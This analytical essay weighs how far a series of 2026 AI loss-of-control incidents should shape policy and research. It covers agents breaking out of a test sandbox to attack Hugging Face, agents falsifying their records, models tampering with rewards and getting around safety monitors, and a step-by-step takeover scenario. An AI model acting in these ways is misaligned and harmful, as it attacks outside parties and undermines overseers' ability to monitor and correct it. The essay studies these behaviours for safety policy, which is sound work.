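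Trade groups opposed Illinois's audits as premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or established safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this argument weak, and the 2028 start date leaves time to fill those gaps. But the concern is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to the White House's December deadline.

The objection about candour is harder to answer. If reporting leads to fines or lawsuits, companies may search less thoroughly for incidents or avoid writing down what they find. But voluntary disclosure also discourages candour, because companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent, as Google did at first. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this disadvantage.

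The Commission already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. GovAI also recommends testing safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly from some penalties. Companies should get this protection only if they have searched their records properly and warned the victims, and it should not cover the harm their agents caused.

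## How much weight incidents should carry in policy and research

How far governments should strengthen these laws depends partly on whether the summer's incidents are early signs of something much worse. The known harm was small, so most of the disagreement is about the future.

### What different people concluded

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that people could stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions". According to a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they preferred policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience to catastrophic risks.

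In September, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), where they treat the summer's events primarily as a security problem. They think known methods of AI control, meaning security designed for agents that may misbehave, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they expect extra investment in control to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. But they don't consider control a solved problem, because more capable agents will need better methods.

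They also admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. The second admission is significant because ordinary security protects people only if companies practise it.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face case a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It concluded that today's models are capable enough for loss-of-control incidents to happen, and that developers may have to slow capabilities work to keep safeguards ahead. Some readers thought this did not go far enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company still regards the problem as mostly prosaic.

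Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She was describing how close a takeover felt, not giving it a 50% probability. She also predicted, more specifically, that the best agents will probably be capable of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, which an assessment like METR's could check.

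David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, wants to stop advanced AI development worldwide. When OpenAI disclosed the attack, he objected to praising the company for its openness. "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk," he said, according to Common Dreams.

Companies have an interest in which of these views prevails. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. A legislator who had relied on it would have seen little reason to regulate how companies train their models.

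### Whether a small failure makes a large one more likely

Whether a small failure is evidence of an existing danger is a separate question from whether it helps cause a larger failure.

As evidence, an incident matters more if it would have been unlikely without the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that agents will seriously resist control as they become more capable. If that is true, they think a case like Hugging Face had an 80% chance of happening by now. If it is false, careless security might still have produced the same case. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

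new probability = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × c)

Here c is the chance that carelessness alone would have produced the case. The probability rises from 10% to 18% if c is 40%, and from 10% to 47% if c is 10%. Much of the dispute between Cotra and people who blame poor security is therefore about how large c is.

The break-in is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack software and given them a flawed sandbox. The agents' cooperation is harder to explain by carelessness. Cotra had not expected separate agents to form large teams, risk their own tasks for each other, or work so hard at manipulating their records. About 7% of the transcripts she studied contained falsified entries. Her surprise is some evidence because she knows the field well, but she described it only after the event. Forecasts that researchers publish before an incident would show more reliably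 what they expected.

Small failures can also cause larger ones. The best experimental evidence comes from the model that Anthropic deliberately trained on environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, it attacked Hugging Face, tampered with its own reward, and tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. A developer that tolerates minor cheating in training may therefore get a model that misbehaves more seriously elsewhere. But the experiment used a higher concentration of flawed tasks than real training would, so it doesn't show how much a few of them matter.

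A failure can also leave something behind for the next agent to use, as OpenAI's message board did, so that each step makes the next one easier.

The same organisational weakness can also underlie both small and large failures. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* describes loss of control as a process that unfolds over time, and treats weaknesses in the surrounding system as indicators of that system's health. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such a weakness in how they handled warning signs. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the company did not respond in time. Some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

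Cotra's takeover scenario depends on a series of failures, each leading to the next. Agents would first set up a covert deployment inside an AI company and compromise the systems meant to detect it. They would then recruit newer models and gain control of the company as it handed over more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems, which could let the agents seize power.

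This argument is coherent, but it has about six steps. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 1.6% chance of happening. At 90% each, the chance would be 53%. The July agents at most came close to the first step. The later steps depend on how much work companies and governments give to AI and how well they watch it. Estimates of how likely those steps are rest mostly on judgement.

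Small failures can also make large ones less likely, because people respond to them. Kapoor and Narayanan see the summer's incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis", because the public learned about rogue behaviour, and reacted fiercely, while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Cotra worries that the next group of agents may hide better. Both could be right, since a warning helps only if the response fixes the cause. OpenAI's early July fix did not, but its later changes to isolation, monitoring and training address much more of what went wrong.

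### Whether the absence of catastrophe is reassuring

Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system in a lasting or catastrophic way. This might be because models are well behaved, because safeguards work, or because models are not yet capable enough. Only the last explanation gets weaker each time a developer releases a more capable model.

In METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the company that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

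The reason for a low risk matters as much as the number. The table compares two imaginary companies whose overall risk is the same:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that its model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that a capable model would try | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that safeguards would fail to stop it | 50% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Overall risk once the model is certainly capable | 25% | 0.5% |

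Almost all of Company A's protection has come from its model's weakness. Its risk could rise a hundredfold without any change in the model's behaviour or the company's safeguards, whereas Company B's could only double. METR's conclusion suggests that Anthropic was more like Company A in July, although nobody knows the real figures.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly depends on its opening claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. The report acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly as models grow, so its conclusion needs checking again for each new model.

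A second METR review reached a similar conclusion about AI systems that do AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

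Failed attempts by agents to get past a safeguard would be better evidence that it works. After the incidents, Anthropic searched recent internal tests that had used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach an external system. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI had also tested its sandbox without finding the flaws its agents later used. Anthropic's result would be much more reassuring if it had published how many models seriously tried to break out.

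### Rules for deciding under uncertainty

Policymakers have to act before these disputes are settled. They could weigh expected harm, act when AI crosses a set threshold, or prefer measures that help in every plausible scenario. These approaches are easier to compare when applied to one proposal, a law requiring developers to keep internal tests offline whenever they have removed a model's usual safeguards.

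**Expected harm** is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added together. Suppose a law costs developers $100 million a year and prevents $50 million a year in ordinary break-ins. On those figures alone, it isn't worth having. But if it also lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, it breaks even. Someone who thinks it lowers that chance by 1 in 1,000 will value the reduction at $1 billion a year, while someone who thinks it lowers it by 1 in a million will value it at $1 million. These figures are invented, but a real calculation would also depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

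Thresholds avoid some of this by fixing in advance what will trigger action. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes its warning levels for this purpose, and one of their designers says in its *Q&A*, "Policymakers need to know when to intervene". A threshold would have helped AISI, which kept allowing open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models.

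However, a threshold based on what a model can do is awkward for isolation, because developers find out what a new model can do by testing it. If the law required isolation only after a test revealed a dangerous ability, that test might run without isolation. The law would need a trigger that developers can check before testing, such as the removal of safeguards or the abilities of the previous model.

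People also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI said only that its next models, the Astra class, "may have" critical cyber capabilities.

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's risk report lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A revision may improve a threshold, but a company has an incentive to loosen a limit as its models approach it. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary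 for flexibility. Government thresholds would be harder to abandon, but mistakes in them would take longer to correct.

Policymakers can justify measures that help in every scenario without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Isolating models from the internet during tests limits the harm from careless staff, and it also helps if models are misaligned. It matters little whether a model's reasoning is biased or merely reckless. Isolation could do harm if offline tests make a model look safer than it is, so the law should allow exceptions for tests that need the internet, with live monitoring.

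The weakness of this rule is that it favours cheap and familiar measures. Some precautions are worthwhile only if the worst scenario is true, and this rule would always reject them. A general pause in AI development illustrates the difference:

| Rule | Isolating internal tests | A general pause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Worthwhile if it prevents even a small chance of catastrophe | Depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe |
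| Thresholds | Worthwhile if the trigger applies before the test | Begins only when models cross an agreed line |
| Helps in every scenario | Passes, with exceptions for some tests | Fails if AI is an ordinary technology |

Isolation does well under all three rules, so legislators can require it without first deciding who is right about takeover. A pause is much more expensive, and the rules give different results for it. The incidents are good enough evidence to justify cheap, reversible precautions now. For the most expensive measures, they support agreeing on thresholds more than acting at once, provided somebody other than the developers decides when a threshold has been crossed.

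### Pauses, pacing and bans

OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed some of their work. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

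These decisions show that companies can stop expensive work at short notice. There is less evidence that the pauses made models safer, since neither company has published a comparison. OpenAI also expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, so a pause by one company does little about the risks from other companies' models.

Coordination is meant to solve that problem. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic endorsed the general aim in August, saying the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable mechanism as soon as possible.

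In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and he gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, but he opposes a general pause.

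The wait is the part most relevant to Cotra's scenario, in which compromised models help shape later ones. Its length seems reasonable based on the summer's incidents. OpenAI published a full account a little over five weeks after its July alert, and Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its first diagnosis. But both were investigating incidents they already knew about. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for seven months, so a wait would be useful only if the developer spent it actively looking for problems.

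The proposal for embedded evaluators has attracted a more basic criticism. In September, Amodei named METR as an example and compared the idea to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and only powers that the company could revoke. The last objection is correct about a voluntary arrangement. A law could fix that problem by giving evaluators a right of access and a duty to report to a regulator, but training enough people without close ties to the companies would take longer.

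Anthropic's behaviour also makes its call for restraint harder to believe. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, though METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Amodei answers such criticism by arguing that a company at the frontier has more influence on the rest of the industry. That may be true, but it would justify almost any amount of acceleration, which is a good reason to put limits in law.

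According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. The charge has some support. Mowshowitz reports that a draft bill Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress would have overridden much of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Large companies can also afford assessments and evaluators more easily than small ones.

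However, some of the November proposals would mainly burden the leading companies. A government that could block risky training would have the most reason to use that power on these companies, which would also reach the waiting period first. Legislators can address the rest of the objection by applying the duties only to the most capable models and leaving state laws in place. Whether the plan benefits Anthropic is also separate from whether it would reduce risk.

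Other proposals go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A ban could prevent catastrophes that no sandbox would, and Krueger's position makes sense for someone who thinks such catastrophes are likely. But the incidents alone do not show that they are likely, since the agents stopped when people shut the tests down. A worldwide ban would also need the agreement of governments that have shown little interest in one.

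The US government already has some power to intervene. Lawfare reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. A Lawfare editor described export controls as a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. They also act at the wrong point for this kind of risk, since the attack on Hugging Face resulted from internal tests of GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release.

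### Questions that became more urgent for researchers

The most urgent research question is how to build tests that predict how a model will behave in real use. Newer models score much better on the re-enactments, but it is disputed why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Until researchers can separate these two effects, they can't tell whether most other fixes have worked.

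Before releasing a model, a developer could use a test to predict how often the model will try to leave its scope in ordinary work, then check the prediction against a sample of real sessions after release. Even a test that gets the rate wrong would be useful if it ranked models correctly. The samples would have to be large. If a model made one attempt per 100,000 sessions, a developer would need to search a million sessions to find about ten. The largest companies have that many sessions, but an outside researcher would need their cooperation.

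Safe stopping should come next, because it is probably the most tractable problem. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI and Anthropic's January case all began with a task that the agent could not complete. In one experiment, giving a model a way out sharply reduced cheating, and researchers can measure this effect with few resources. They don't yet know whether a trained willingness to stop persists during a run of several days or under pressure from other agents.

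The behaviour of large groups of agents is harder to study, and only one major case has been documented. It still deserves more attention than a single case would suggest, because the safety tests that companies describe mostly examine one agent at a time. Researchers could run the same tasks with groups of one, ten and 100 agents, with and without a way to communicate. This is expensive because a trial with 100 agents costs about as much as 100 single runs but provides only one observation of group behaviour, since the agents influence each other.

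Cotra suggests measuring the number of agents, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their unwanted goals are, and how much they deceive. Tracking these separately would be more informative than asking whether a new incident is "worse". For example, a larger group of agents that was easier to detect might be less dangerous than a small one that hid well.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most additional money into control. They call for better methods for controlling more capable agents, tools that make existing methods usable, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt them. The summer's incidents strongly support the last two, since simple measures such as closing a connection would have prevented several of them. But control also depends on monitors and infrastructure that agents might compromise, and Anthropic's experiment shows that training can greatly change how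 often a model attacks. Alignment research is therefore still necessary, even if control research brings quicker results.

### The danger of preparing for the last incident

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that future incidents may look different, and their history supports the warning. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imagined reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training and changed the tasks responsible. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it repaired them. Models trained afterwards still attacked real people in July. Anthropic suspects these efforts prevented something worse, which is plausible but hard to test.

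It is useful to check whether a new safeguard would still work if the agent behaved differently. Cutting a test off from the internet would stop an agent pursuing money as well as one pursuing a flag, but a monitor trained on July's transcripts might recognise only agents that reason like the ones in those transcripts. Both safeguards are worth having, but a developer should not count the monitor as protection against unfamiliar failures until someone has tested it on such failures.

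Funders can guard against the same mistake by reserving part of their budget for work on failures that have not happened yet. They can use hazard analysis, such as the method that Barrett and colleagues adapted from safety engineering, to help decide where to look. How much to reserve is a matter of judgement. A small share may be enough at first, because many known problems are cheap to fix and still common, but the share should grow as companies fix those problems.

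### Competing with other harms from AI

Focusing on rogue agents may also draw attention away from other problems. *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026) describes the problems AI causes as "widespread and multiplying" but says that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Rogue incidents would not be a high priority if measured only by the harm they have done, so the case for giving them more weight rests on what they might lead to.

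80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* makes that case. The career-advice organisation has ranked losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and thinks a global catastrophe could follow within one to ten years. The ranking long predates the incidents, so they are not its main basis. A reader who found the earlier arguments unconvincing should give the incidents some weight, but not necessarily enough to rank loss of control above every other problem.

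Kapoor and Narayanan offer a reasonable way to divide the effort. They want society to build defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and military uses of AI, and they reject the idea that the list of dangers from rogue agents is endless. Many of these defences would protect people whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI agent acting on its own. But a list of specific risks can leave out the one that matters, particularly if agents gain access to many kinds of system at once.

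The competition is also less direct because different problems need different resources. Developers would pay for their own sandboxes, and the security engineers who build them usually wouldn't otherwise be studying AI's effects on employment. Legislators' time is scarcer, but they can use it well by choosing rules that serve several purposes. *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, a July essay, proposes outside auditors for internal use of AI, mandatory logs for untested models, and reports of serious incidents. The logs and reports could also help investigators when a person misuses a model or a model malfunctions.
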